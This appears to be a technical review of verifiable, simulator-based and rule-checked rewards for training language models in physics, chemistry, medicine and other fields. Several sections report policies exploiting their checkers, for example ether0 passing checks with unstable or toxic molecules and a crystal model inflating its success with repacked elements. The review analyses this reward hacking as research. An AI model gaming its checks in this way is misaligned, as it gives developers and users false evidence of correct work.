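*Discretisation error* arises because a simulator moves time forward in small steps. The simplest method, Euler's, treats the speed and the force as constant during each step. Starting when the block touches the spring and using steps of 0.005 seconds, it gives a compression of 0.175 m instead of 0.157 m. With a 10 percent tolerance, the check would reject the correct answer and accept version (b), which is 0.185 m. Steps a tenth as long bring the result down to 0.158 m. A better method, which updates the speed first and then moves the block at the new speed, gives 0.157 m even with the longer steps. The usual test for this kind of error is to shorten the steps and see whether the result changes.

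That test does not help if the simulator has the wrong physics, because the simulator will then converge on the wrong answer. Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026), in *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, point out that simulators of the same system can differ in their assumptions and give different results. One of their test cases uses six epidemic simulators that divide the population into different groups. Their system changes one assumption or parameter at a time, runs the simulator again and measures how much the output changes. For the block, this would show how much the friction under the spring affects the output.

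The scene can also fail to match the problem, as in version (e). In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) asked a language-model agent to turn three competition problems into MuJoCo scenes. When the agent wrote raw simulator code, only one scene was right, and the others had missing components or errors in the joints or the spatial layout. When it used a simpler language built around physical parts, all three worked after minor corrections. Three problems are too few to estimate an error rate, but a reward would need reliable translations of thousands of problems.

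### Starting from the scene

Prabhudesai and colleagues avoid most of the translation problem by working in the opposite direction. Their system, Sim2Reason, creates a scene first and then writes a question about it:

1. It randomly combines ready-made parts, such as a mass on a movable pulley, using rules about which parts can connect.
2. MuJoCo runs the scene and records quantities such as velocities and forces. If an acceleration suddenly spikes, perhaps because a block has hit a pulley, the program cuts the recording off there.
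3. Template sentences describe the parts and their connections. The program then picks an object, a quantity and a time, and asks, for example, for the velocity of block A after 3 seconds.
4. A filter removes one part of the scene at a time, or glues a joint together, and runs the simulation again. If the answer stays the same, it discards the question.

The filter is meant to remove questions that have shortcuts. For example, if a block slides on a movable wedge, a solver can sometimes get the right number by treating the two as a single object. The filter discards about 15 percent of questions. It would discard a question about the block's speed at the bottom of our ramp, because removing the spring doesn't change the answer. It wouldn't protect against version (e), though, because friction under the spring is neither a part nor a joint.

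The policy earns a reward if its final answer is within 5 percent of the simulated value. Most of the models trained on about 6,400 simulated questions and no real ones. Prabhudesai and colleagues then tested them on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad.

| Model | Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 10.7% | 15.1% |
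| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 35.6% | 40.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 5 to 10 percentage points, but the detailed results show 4.3 to 7.5, which is only three to six problems out of 77. All five models did improve, however.

Only part of the gain comes from simulated physics. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on 17,000 real mathematics problems instead raised its Olympiad score to 10.0 percent, a gain more than half as large as the one from simulated questions. The filter seems to matter a lot, since without it the same model reached only 7.1 percent, barely above its starting score. The format matters too, since questions with symbolic answers raised the score to only 7.5 percent. Imitation did worse than reinforcement learning. After the 32-billion-parameter model learned from 200,000 solutions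 written by stronger models, its Olympiad score fell by 3.9 points.

The evidence for gains beyond the simulator's scope is mixed. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 78.4 to 82.8 percent on MATH-500, which contains no simulated scenes. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star, which Sim2Reason has no parts to represent. The model failed it in all eight attempts before training and solved it in four of eight afterwards. In another example, about the region that a thrown ball can reach, the untrained model wrongly assumed that a throw at 45 degrees traces the region's edge, and the trained model did not. This was an error in modelling, not calculation, so training with an outcome reward can evidently accompany better modelling. But these examples were selected, so they don't show how often such improvements occur.

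### Rewarding accuracy on a continuous scale

Many simulators work by approximately solving partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary over space and time, such as the temperature in a metal bar. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (RLVP), train models to write programs that solve these equations. A checker runs each program on hidden test cases, compares the output with that of a reference solver, and computes the reward

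R = V × exp(−E/0.05) × exp(−L/2).

- V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise.
- E is the size of the difference between the program's solution and the reference solution, divided by the size of the reference solution.
- L measures consistency with the equation. Substituting an exact solution into the equation leaves zero, while an approximate one leaves a *residual*. L is the relative difference between the program's residual and the reference solver's, which isn't zero either.

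A program with a 1 percent error and twice the reference residual scores 0.82 × 0.61 = 0.50. If the error is 50 percent, it scores almost zero.

Cai and colleagues interpret each exponential as the probability of passing a test whose tolerance is random. For E, the average tolerance is 5 percent. If the same formula scored answers to the block problem, version (d) would get 0.36 and version (e) 0.67, whereas a fixed tolerance would give each either 0 or 1, depending on where it was set. Graded scores help GRPO because a group of wrong programs still provides a training signal if some are less wrong than others. But an answer whose modelling error has a small numerical effect, such as version (e), earns most of the reward.

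The reference solvers are approximate as well. Cai and colleagues check them by refining the grid, solving problems constructed to have known solutions, and comparing the solvers' output with published results. They acknowledge that exact verification is generally impossible for these equations.

The models first imitated 2,048 example programs and then trained with the reward on eight types of equation. A program counts as successful if its error is at most 1 percent.

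| Model | Parameters | Success on one attempt, before → after | At least one success in eight, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 0% → 63% | 0% → 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 0% → 68% | 0% → 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 billion | 6% → 89% | 19% → 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extra training | undisclosed | 24% | 50% |

The comparison with Claude favours the trained models because their training covered these eight types of equation. Claude, a 2025 model, also had no chance to debug its programs.

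Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the physics terms in the reward. When Cai and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for programs that ran and returned valid output, it succeeded on 58 percent of single attempts. Adding the accuracy term raised this to 71 percent. The full reward also includes the residual term, which checks consistency with the equation. The model trained with it succeeded on 68 percent, so this check had no visible benefit on familiar equations.

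The residual term may help on new types of equation. On ten types absent from training, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full reward succeeded at least once in eight attempts 57 percent of the time, up from 28 percent after imitation alone. Without the residual term, the figure was 33 percent, although this comes from a separate comparison that may differ in other ways. The model learned to solve the heat equation, but several other new types remained difficult.

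### What checking steps would require

Sim2Reason rewards a final number and RLVP rewards the output of a finished program. Both are outcome rewards, because neither scores the steps that led to that result.

A simulator produces the information needed to check many steps. In the block problem, it could record the energy lost on the rough patch, 0.98 J. Version (d) gives 1.47 J in line 3, which is 50 percent too high, so a check with even a loose tolerance would reject that line. The final answer is only 5.1 percent off because friction removes a small share of the energy and the square root roughly halves the remaining error. Checking steps would therefore make the mistake easier to detect and show where it occurred.

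To check a solution against a simulation, the checker would need to match each quantity in the solution to an object and a time in the simulation. For "the energy lost to friction", it would have to compute the work that friction does from when the block enters the patch to when it leaves. The checker would also have to handle solutions that use another method, perhaps forces and accelerations, and return "not applicable" for quantities that never occur in the scene, such as the speed the block would have had without friction. For RLVP, it would have to test parts of a program separately, such as how it handles the boundaries.

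Simulation could also test some modelling decisions, which the other checks mostly can't. If a solver ignores air resistance, the program can run the scene with and without it, much as Yang and colleagues vary their simulators' assumptions. If the compression barely changes, the solver was right to ignore air resistance. This test requires a simulator that includes air resistance and a scene that doesn't depend on the solver's reading of the problem. None of these experiments trained a policy on such a check.

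### Learned simulators as soft checkers

Biology has few simulators based on exact laws, so some researchers use a neural network trained on experimental data instead. Its predictions can serve as a *soft* check, which returns a probability rather than pass or fail.

*rbio1* (Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a 3-billion-parameter language model. The model answered yes-or-no questions about whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell is likely to change the activity of another. In one experiment, a small network learned from data on three cell lines and predicted the results for a fourth. The language model's reward for each answer was the probability that the network gave to it. The resulting models did about as well as models trained directly on experimental data from the same three cell lines.

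A broader comparison shows some drawbacks. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on questions whose right answer is yes and the accuracy on those whose right answer is no, so guessing gives about 50 percent.

| Source of the reward | Full training data | One fifth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.2% | – |
| Network predictions | 85.5% | 79.2% |
| Experimental results | 88.3% | 80.4% |
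| Random mixture of both | – | 82.5% |

Predictions are therefore a useful substitute when experiments are scarce, and a useful supplement to a small set of real results. But if the network gives a probability of 0.7 to a wrong answer, the policy gets more reward for repeating the mistake than for correcting it. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, the developers' own account, acknowledges that soft rewards risk producing an inaccurate model. A bigger network may not solve the problem. *Virtual cells*, a review of the field, reports that larger or more complex cell models do not consistently make better predictions under conditions unlike their training data.

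The reward from the network covers only the answer, not the biological explanation. Istrate and colleagues also tried rewarding explanations that contained the right keywords from a database of gene functions, but a bare list of those keywords would score as well as a sound argument. Expert checks of each reasoning step in biology are expensive or unavailable, so *DC-W2S* (2026) trains a process reward model on weak labels.

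### When optimisation finds the simulator's mistakes

How easily a policy can exploit a simulator depends on whether it controls what goes into the simulation. In Sim2Reason, the policy only submits a number, which the checker compares with a stored result. The policy can learn a shortcut or a systematic error in the simulator, but it can't choose inputs that make the simulator fail. When a policy designs the object to be simulated, optimisation favours designs to which the simulator gives too high a score.

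*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2020 case in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a world built with MuJoCo. After the developers fixed one exploit, the agents kept finding others. The seekers eventually learned to get past the hiders' walls by "surfing" on boxes, which relied on a bug in the physics.

Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, describe two exploits, each arising from a different source of simulation error. A language model proposed arrangements of solar panels, and a search program kept improving the ones that collected the most simulated sunlight. The search involved no training, but like training it favoured whatever raised the score. The first designs had panels floating in mid-air, because the simulator modelled light but not structural support. After a patch required every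 panel to connect to the ground, the search found stacks of panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The simulator's light rays passed through these without casting shadows, a discretisation error. With both exploits blocked, the best design collected 2.9 percent more energy than a human-designed structure with the same panel area.

Learned scorers can be even easier to exploit, since their errors are harder to find and patch. In drug design, for example, programs generate molecules that a classifier predicts will act on a target. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues (2019) trained one classifier to guide the search and two others as controls. One control used the same data with a different random seed, and the other used a separate half of the data. As the search progressed, the guiding classifier's scores rose while the controls' scores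 stalled at much lower values or fell. They concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the guiding classifier.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap but disputed the explanation. The classifiers already gave conflicting scores to ordinary molecules that the search had not produced. On one dataset, the molecules that the guiding classifier scored highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the control classifier, which was trained on separate data. Each dataset had only 40 to 140 active molecules. The gap largely disappeared when they used classifiers whose scores agreed before the search and started the search from similar molecules.

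So a widening gap between two scorers doesn't prove that optimisation caused the disagreement. Both scorers can also rate bad results highly. Even in the repaired experiments, the search produced molecules that no chemist would want, some with long repeated chains of rings, and both classifiers gave them high scores.

*PairIT* (2026) reports a clearer case of exploitation, in which a policy trained to improve existing molecules collapsed onto a few that the learned property model scored too highly. A penalty for moving too far from the starting molecule prevented the collapse while keeping predicted activity high.

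*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a model that designs crystals. A neural network estimated each crystal's energy, and the reward favoured crystals that were novel and nearly as stable as known materials. The share of designs that met a standard benchmark's criteria rose from 13.4 to 37.6 percent, but 53.5 percent of these were known elements, such as magnesium, packed in a different way. Compounds that met the criteria made up only about 17.5 percent of all designs, so most of the apparent gain came from repacked elements.

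They then added safeguards one at a time, each after the policy had exploited an earlier version of the reward. The final version reached 45.5 percent, with almost no single-element crystals. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation agreed with the network on 63 of 67 designs.

One safeguard returns "not applicable" when a crystal can be compared with fewer than 12 known materials, and leaves that crystal out of the update. Single-element crystals always have too few comparisons, so under this rule they would have received no penalty, and training would have shifted towards them. Prakash and colleagues therefore gave them the minimum reward.

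## What can be checked in each scientific field

Prakash and colleagues could test their network's energy estimates against a slower quantum-mechanical calculation. Many fields have nothing comparable. The table compares what programs can check in each field and roughly what resources one check takes, excluding setup.

| Field | Steps a program can check | Tool | Typical cost | Decisions no tool reaches |
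|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics and structures | Balances of force and energy, stresses, deflections | Computer algebra, physics engines, finite-element software | Milliseconds to hours | Which loads and supports to include, what to ignore |
| Circuits | Voltages, currents, timing | SPICE | Under a second for a small circuit | What the circuit is for, what it will connect to |
| Thermodynamics | Energy and entropy balances, properties of fluids | Property libraries | Milliseconds | Whether the system is isolated or in equilibrium |
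| Quantum mechanics | Normalisation, positivity, energies of small systems | Matrix libraries | Milliseconds, but rises steeply with each particle | Which interactions to include |
| Chemistry: stoichiometry | Atoms and charge | A matrix product | Milliseconds | Which products form |
| Chemistry: mechanism | Electrons and valence at each step | Chemistry libraries | Milliseconds | Whether the reaction takes this route |
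| Chemistry: synthesis | Availability of ingredients, predicted product | Catalogues, learned predictors | Seconds | Whether the reaction works well enough in a flask |
| Molecular biology | Translation of a gene into a protein, matches to a database | Sequence libraries, learned predictors | Seconds, or weeks for an experiment | Whether a result in one cell type holds in another |
| Materials | Charge balance, spacing of atoms, estimated stability | Learned energy models, quantum-mechanical calculations | Seconds to days | Whether anyone can make the material |
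| Climate and earth science | Budgets of energy, water and carbon | Simple balance models, full climate models | Milliseconds to weeks | Which processes to include |
| Medicine | Doses, risk scores, guideline rules | Calculators, decision trees | Milliseconds, plus labelling by people or models | Whether the evidence applies to this patient |
| Statistics and economics | Estimates, standard errors, accounting identities | Statistical software | Seconds | Whether an association is causal |
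| Robotics | Final positions, collisions, timing | Physics simulators, logic monitors | Seconds in simulation, minutes on hardware | Whether the success test captures the task |

### Circuits and structures

SPICE, a circuit simulator from the early 1970s, reads a *netlist*, a text file that lists the components and the points they connect. It then finds the voltages at which the currents into each point add up to zero.

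Suppose the task is to power a 5 V sensor from a 10 V battery. A solver connects two 10 kΩ resistors in series across the battery and takes the output from the point between them. SPICE gives 5.00 V, so the design passes. But the sensor draws current. If it behaves like a 1 kΩ resistor, adding it to the netlist lowers the output to 0.83 V. Both simulations are accurate, but the first omits the sensor because the solver misunderstood the specification. SPICE can't detect this mistake if the same solver writes the netlist.

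Standard SPICE components are also idealised. A 10 Ω resistor with 10 V across it gives off 10 W of heat, which would destroy an ordinary quarter-watt resistor, but the simulated one works indefinitely. A reward based on simulated voltages therefore does not penalise a policy for such a design.

In structural engineering, how far a beam sags depends on how it is held. With a load at its middle, a beam that rests freely on two supports sags four times as far as the same beam with both ends clamped. Finite-element software, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves for the forces between them, gives an accurate answer for whichever supports the solver enters, but real joints fall somewhere between these two cases.

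Solvers of textbook problems often don't have to make such decisions. *SymPyBench* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,045 variants of undergraduate physics problems, each with Python code that computes the answer. About 34 percent are in mechanics and 27 percent in electricity and magnetism. A language model wrote the code, which reproduced the expected answers for about 88 percent of problems, and the team discarded the rest.

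In one problem, a winch motor draws 23.7 A at 128 V while lifting a 4,200 N load 6.44 m in 30.7 seconds. The motor consumes 3,034 W, and lifting takes 881 W. The solver is told to assume that the motor's resistance turns the other 2,153 W into heat, which gives a resistance of 3.83 Ω. If friction in the gears caused half of the loss, the resistance would be 1.92 Ω, but the code would still give 3.83 Ω.

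Imani and colleagues write that the units library Pint keeps units consistent across all operations. But the code in this example converts the inputs to standard units and then strips the units before calculating anything, so a dimensionally wrong formula would run without an error.

### Chemistry and the loopholes in ether0's rewards

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the research organisation FutureHouse. They trained it with GRPO on 640,730 chemistry problems. Every answer is a molecule or a reaction in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. The 18 tasks use four kinds of reward:

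| Source of the reward | Tasks | Approximate number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Code compares the answer with a known molecule | Converting names to structures, identifying natural compounds, predicting reactions, matching descriptions | 265,000 |
| Code tests stated conditions | Completing a fragment, matching a formula, including given chemical groups | 168,000 |
| A trained model makes a prediction, alongside checks by code | Changing a molecule's solubility, proposing a one-step synthesis | 183,000 |
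| Multiple choice with a measured answer | Safety, scent, receptor binding and six other properties | 16,000 |

The team used multiple choice for properties that no program predicts accurately.

For synthesis, a lookup confirms that every ingredient is for sale, and then a neural network called the Molecular Transformer predicts what the reaction will produce. The prediction must match the target molecule. The network answered only 64.1 percent of the questions on the team's reaction-prediction test correctly, though it may do better on the synthesis problems because their targets came from well-established reaction types. ether0, the policy being trained, reached 70 percent on the same test, so it became better at predicting reactions than the network used to check its syntheses.

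The policy could pass the tests of stated conditions with implausible molecules. When a task specified the number of oxygen atoms, the policy could reach it by inserting peroxides, which contain two oxygen atoms bonded together and are often unstable. When a task asked for higher solubility, the policy could add hydrazines, which are reactive and often toxic. The team tried to exclude implausible molecules with handwritten rules, trained models and a standard score for drug-likeness, but the policy could exploit all of these checks.

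Comparing proposed molecules with ones chemists had made worked better. The program cuts each proposed molecule into its rings and into fragments, each made up of an atom and everything within two bonds of it. It accepts the molecule only if every ring and fragment appears in a collection drawn from known molecules. Narayanan and colleagues call this check essential, but it rejects any molecule with a new kind of ring, even if a chemist could make it.

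Even with this check, the policy used too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but undesirable in drugs. The team removed answers with such groups from some of the data used to combine specialised versions of the model. In the last 50 of the 434 final updates, it also gave a bonus to correct answers that contained none of a list of unwanted groups.

All of these are outcome rewards. As training progressed, the reasoning began to include made-up chemicals, garbled formatting and characters from other alphabets. After the team filtered out reasoning with Arabic characters between two stages, Cyrillic characters appeared in the next one. *ether0*, FutureHouse's own announcement (Rodriques and White, 2025), mentions an invented word, "reductamol", and reports that the reasoning became more alien with longer training. Chemists who rated a sample of the final model's reasoning still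 found it generally coherent. Filtering out bad reasoning between stages raised test accuracy by a few percentage points.

### Rule-checked rewards in medicine

Medicine has few exact equations, but some medical judgments follow written rules. Researchers who review clinical trials rate each trial's *risk of bias*, the risk that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting distorted the result. Guidelines from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews, divide this judgment into fixed questions. For the assignment of patients to treatments, a reviewer asks:

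1. Does the report say how the trial assigned patients?
2. Was the method random?
3. Could anyone have predicted the sequence?
4. Did the groups differ at the start?

A decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,400 examples of this task. Their reward gives credit for choosing the right question at each step, answering it correctly and reaching the right rating. The table shows accuracy on 1,846 test cases from Cochrane reviews.

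| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.9% |
| Right questions only | 34.4% |
| Right questions and answers | 40.2% |
| Final rating, plus step scores from a medical PRM | 76.8% |
| Final rating, plus step scores from a general language model | 78.2% |
| Final rating only | 81.5% |
| Final rating and right questions | 83.1% |
| Final rating, right questions and answers | 87.9% |

Adding rule-based checks of steps to the outcome reward raised accuracy by 6.4 points on this test, and by 2.1 and 3.9 points on two others. Using learned judges of steps gave lower accuracy than the outcome reward alone, although the paper's text describes them as an improvement.

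The step rewards helped little without the outcome reward. This is surprising, because the decision tree determines the rating once the answers are known. Perhaps the model learned to answer some of the questions but not to apply the tree.

The rules also check less than the term "rule-checked" suggests. The program only compares the model's answers with stored ones, and no rule determines whether a paragraph in a trial report describes a random method. A 405-billion-parameter language model produced the stored answers by reading the reports, and people then checked its annotations.

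Without any stored answers, a program can check whether the rating follows from the model's own answers. After training, the rating followed in 89.5 percent of cases, compared with 50.7 percent for the 405-billion-parameter model. But a model can misread the report, apply the tree correctly and still pass this check, much as version (d) of the block problem passes an algebra check when its mistake comes early.

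*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, also requires supporting evidence, to distinguish a justified rating from a lucky guess. Medical exam questions have no such decision tree. For these, *MedPRMBench* (2026) tested a learned PRM on 64 solutions per question from each of three 8-billion-parameter models. The PRM's step scores did not reliably rank whole solutions, and they added only a little to a majority vote.

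### Robotics

A robot's task can have a simple definition of success, such as "the cup is on the shelf". A simulator records the cup's exact position, but a real robot has to estimate it from sensors. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robot policies, the programs that control robots, and compares them on *availability* (how few resources they need, and how early and often they give a result) and *credibility* (how informative a high score is about the task). Across the survey, credibility falls as availability rises.

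The simplest verifier is a *goal predicate*, a true-or-false test of the final state. It is very easy to run in simulation, where developers use it to score benchmarks, filter training data and supply rewards. But a robot that puts a cup on a shelf passes even if it knocked over a glass on the way. On benchmarks that check safety separately, policies that completed more tasks were not safer.

Other verifiers check the whole movement. For example, a rule might require the gripper to close within 0.25 m of the table. A program can score the margin, which is +0.15 m if the gripper closes at 0.10 m and −0.05 m if it closes at 0.30 m. But using this score as a reward also gives a higher reward for getting closer to the table than the task requires.

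Some verifiers can prove that a robot will never enter an unsafe state, provided the assumed equations of motion describe the real robot. If a neural network approximates the function the proof relies on, the guarantee also requires a separate verification step. The experiments for one such method did not include this step.

On real robots, developers often use pretrained models to judge outcomes from images or video. These models can get outcomes wrong that are obvious to people, and one classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Wan and colleagues also note that robotics researchers have barely measured how far a policy can optimise against a learned verifier before the score stops tracking performance on the task.

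### Biology, climate and statistics

Andrew White, one of ether0's developers, argues in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House* that observations and measurements drive biology more than computer models do. Rewards in such fields therefore tend to compare answers with existing data. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a scientific model with this kind of reward, which is also an outcome reward. The reward program checks classifications against labels, scores predicted sites by their overlap with the recorded ones, and accepts numbers within a tolerance.

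In climate science, a solver can satisfy the governing equations and still get the wrong answer. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and must radiate about the same amount. Thermal radiation is given by σT⁴, where σ is a known constant and T is temperature. Setting this equal to 238 W/m² gives 255 K, or −18 °C. The units balance, the algebra is correct and energy is conserved, but Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 K, or 15 °C. The calculation leaves out the greenhouse effect, so it gives the temperature at which the planet radiates to space instead of the temperature at the ground.

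A full climate model includes the greenhouse effect, but a long run can take weeks on a supercomputer. It also has to approximate clouds, many of which are smaller than its grid cells.

In statistics, a program can redo every calculation without settling what the numbers mean. A well-known comparison from 1986 gives the success rates of two treatments for kidney stones:

| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
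|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better for both sizes of stone but worse overall, because doctors used it more often for large stones, which are harder to treat. All the percentages are correct. Comparing within each size is fairer here because stone size influenced the choice of treatment. If patients had instead been grouped by something the treatment changed, such as blood pressure afterwards, comparing within groups could have hidden part of the treatment's effect. Readers can't tell from the table alone whether the grouping factor influenced the treatment or was changed by it.

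### What makes a field checkable

Programs can check more of the work in a field that has quantities with units, governing equations, a fast way to compute how a proposed system will behave, and a standard notation. Introductory mechanics and circuit design have all four. Notation helps a lot in chemistry, where programs can read answers written in SMILES without interpreting prose. Narayanan and colleagues chose chemistry partly because molecules are short when written as text, unlike genetic sequences or descriptions of crystals.

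Being able to compute behaviour with little computation matters most for design problems, where good answers are hard to find but easy to test. Chemical synthesis lacks a reliable test of this kind. How hard a molecule is to make depends on which part of it reacts, which of its groups survive the reaction and which ingredients a chemist can buy, and no simple formula captures all of this.

Risk-of-bias assessment can be checked because experts have agreed on a fixed set of questions and answers. That agreement doesn't extend to other fields. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) offers a shared interface for checkers in different fields to return scores, but each field still needs its own criteria.

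Most measurements of how many steps can be checked come from mathematics and physics. Examples are the 94.2 percent for Zi and colleagues' schema and the 83 percent for Gao and colleagues' checker, but neither figure is the share of steps that a program checked correctly.

In the chemistry and medicine experiments, the design of the reward determines how many of the reasoning steps are checked. Ether0's rewards check none of its reasoning steps, while the rewards used by Pronesti and colleagues check every step because the format allows only the guideline's questions. These figures don't measure how much of a chemist's or reviewer's ordinary reasoning a program could check.

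### Steps that resist checking everywhere

*PhysPRM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts mistakes in physics solutions into four types: applying the wrong physical mechanism, misjudging the state of the system, misunderstanding a process, and calculating incorrectly. Algebra checks mainly catch calculation errors.

An object that only just reaches the top of a smooth circular track must have a speed v there that satisfies v² = gR, where R is the track's radius. In one example, the solver sets this speed to zero, but the object would leave the track before it got that slow. The mistake passes a unit check, and the rest of the solution can still conserve energy. A simulation would expose the mistake if it let the object leave the track.

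Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) to find such errors, using labels from a larger language model. Before this training, the model tended to label most steps as correct, so it rarely identified wrong ones.

Four kinds of decision remain hard to check in every field. A program can help with each, but only after someone has made part of the judgment.

| Decision | Example | What a program can do, and what it needs |
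|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Ignoring the greenhouse effect | Compare the results of rival models, if someone lists them |
| Choice of approximation | Treating sin θ as θ for a pendulum | Estimate the error, if someone gives the range of θ and the accuracy required |
| Relevance of evidence | Applying a trial in adults to a child | Confirm that the trial report contains the quoted result, if someone identifies the passage |
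| Causal interpretation | Comparing kidney stone treatments within each stone size | Work out which comparison is valid, if someone states what influences what |

Approximations are the easiest of these to check, because a program can often compare the approximate result with a more exact one. Relevance is harder to check, because a quotation can be accurate and still have no bearing on the question.

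## Combining check results with a learned reward model

A learned reward model can score any step, including a choice of model or approximation that no program can verify, but its scores can be wrong. Checks are more reliable but cover fewer steps. *Anchoring* means using check results to label, filter, correct or override a learned reward model's scores. Developers can do this when they train the reward model or, more directly, when they compute the reward. The second approach needs a formula that combines a check result and a learned score into one number.

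### Four rules

Let v be the check result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let s be the learned score, between 0 and 1. The reward r can then be:

- **A weighted sum.** r = wv + (1 − w)s, where the developer chooses the weight w.
- **A hard filter.** r = s, unless a check fails. In that case the program discards the step or gives it 0.
- **A gate.** r = v × s, so the learned score counts only if a trusted check passes.
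- **A ranking within bands.** The program separates a group's solutions into passes and failures. Within each set it rescales the learned scores to q, which runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Passes get r = (1 − β) + 2βq and failures get r = −α + 2αq. With α = β = 0.05, passes lie between 0.95 and 1.05 and failures between −0.05 and 0.05.

The filter and the gate differ only when no check applies. If a solution is too vague to check, the filter leaves its learned score unchanged, while the gate gives it no reward.

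Version (d) of the block problem, which uses h instead of d in the friction term, passes the checks on units, algebra and energy balance. It fails a limiting-case check that sets d to zero. Suppose a group contains only version (d), which the learned reward model scores at 0.8, and the correct solution, which it scores at 0.6.

| Rule | Correct solution | (d), if it passes every check used | (d), if one check catches it |
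|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Hard filter | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Gate | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Bands, α = β = 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.05 |

If version (d) passes every check, v is the same for both solutions, so all four rules rank them by the learned score alone. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so in a group of two, even a tiny gap in its favor gives version (d) an advantage of +1 and the correct solution −1.

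The rules differ more if the reward model detects the error and gives version (d) a score of 0.1. The gate then cuts the reward for version (d) to 0.1, while the bands cut it only to 0.95, against 1.05 for the correct solution. In a larger group made up mostly of failures, both band rewards would be well above average, so training would reinforce version (d) despite its low score.

If a check catches version (d), only the weighted sum can still rank it above the correct solution. This happens when version (d)'s learned score exceeds the correct solution's by more than w/(1 − w), which is 0.11 for w = 0.1. It cannot happen when w is at least 0.5.

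*Agentic Reward Modeling* is an early proposal to combine a preference model's scores with verifiable signals of correctness, and some later systems give the checks very little weight. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent. A language-model judge scores each prediction from 5 to 25, and for some of the data a program also returns either 0 or 25. The reward weights the judge's score and the program's 9 to 1. Failing the program's test lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while the judge's score can move it by 18, so the program has little influence even though the paper calls it an "objective anchor".

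The gate is useful when the learned score measures something other than correctness. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to fix bugs in code. A fix that failed its tests earned zero reward, and a fix that passed earned a second model's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent and the edits stayed about as small as human ones, whereas a policy trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite the program from scratch. Under this rule the average reward is the pass rate times the average learned score among passing solutions, so the developer has no weight to tune. The learned score must not go below zero, or a fix that passes could earn less than one that fails.

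Other gates work similarly. *SymbolicLM* (2026), a system that finds formulas to fit data, gives a numerical reward only to expressions that pass a validity check. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) adds a threshold to the gate so that noisy scores for reasoning and visual evidence don't pull the policy away from right answers. Zi and colleagues' schema checker is a hard filter.

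### A passed check that overrides the learned score

Qu and colleagues built QuantumQA, a set of 92,749 quantum mechanics questions, and trained 8-billion-parameter policies on it. Their reward has three dimensions: mathematical correctness, physical consistency and instruction following. For each solution:

1. GPT-4o extracts the numbers, matrices or formulas to be tested.
2. Scripts test them, using symbolic algebra for the mathematics and constraints such as unitarity for the physics. There are 12 scripts in all.
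3. Each of the first two dimensions gets a result v: satisfied (1), violated (−1) or unavailable (0). No script covers instruction following.
4. A 4-billion-parameter reward model gives every dimension a score s and a weight, both between 0 and 1.
5. The program computes a fused score, λ(v) + (1 − λ(v))s, for each dimension, multiplies it by the weight, and adds up the results.

The value of λ is 1 for "satisfied", 0 for "unavailable" and a small positive number for "violated". Taking 0.1 for that number gives:

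| Check result | Fused score if s = 0.2 | Fused score if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unavailable | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Violated | 0.28 | 0.91 |

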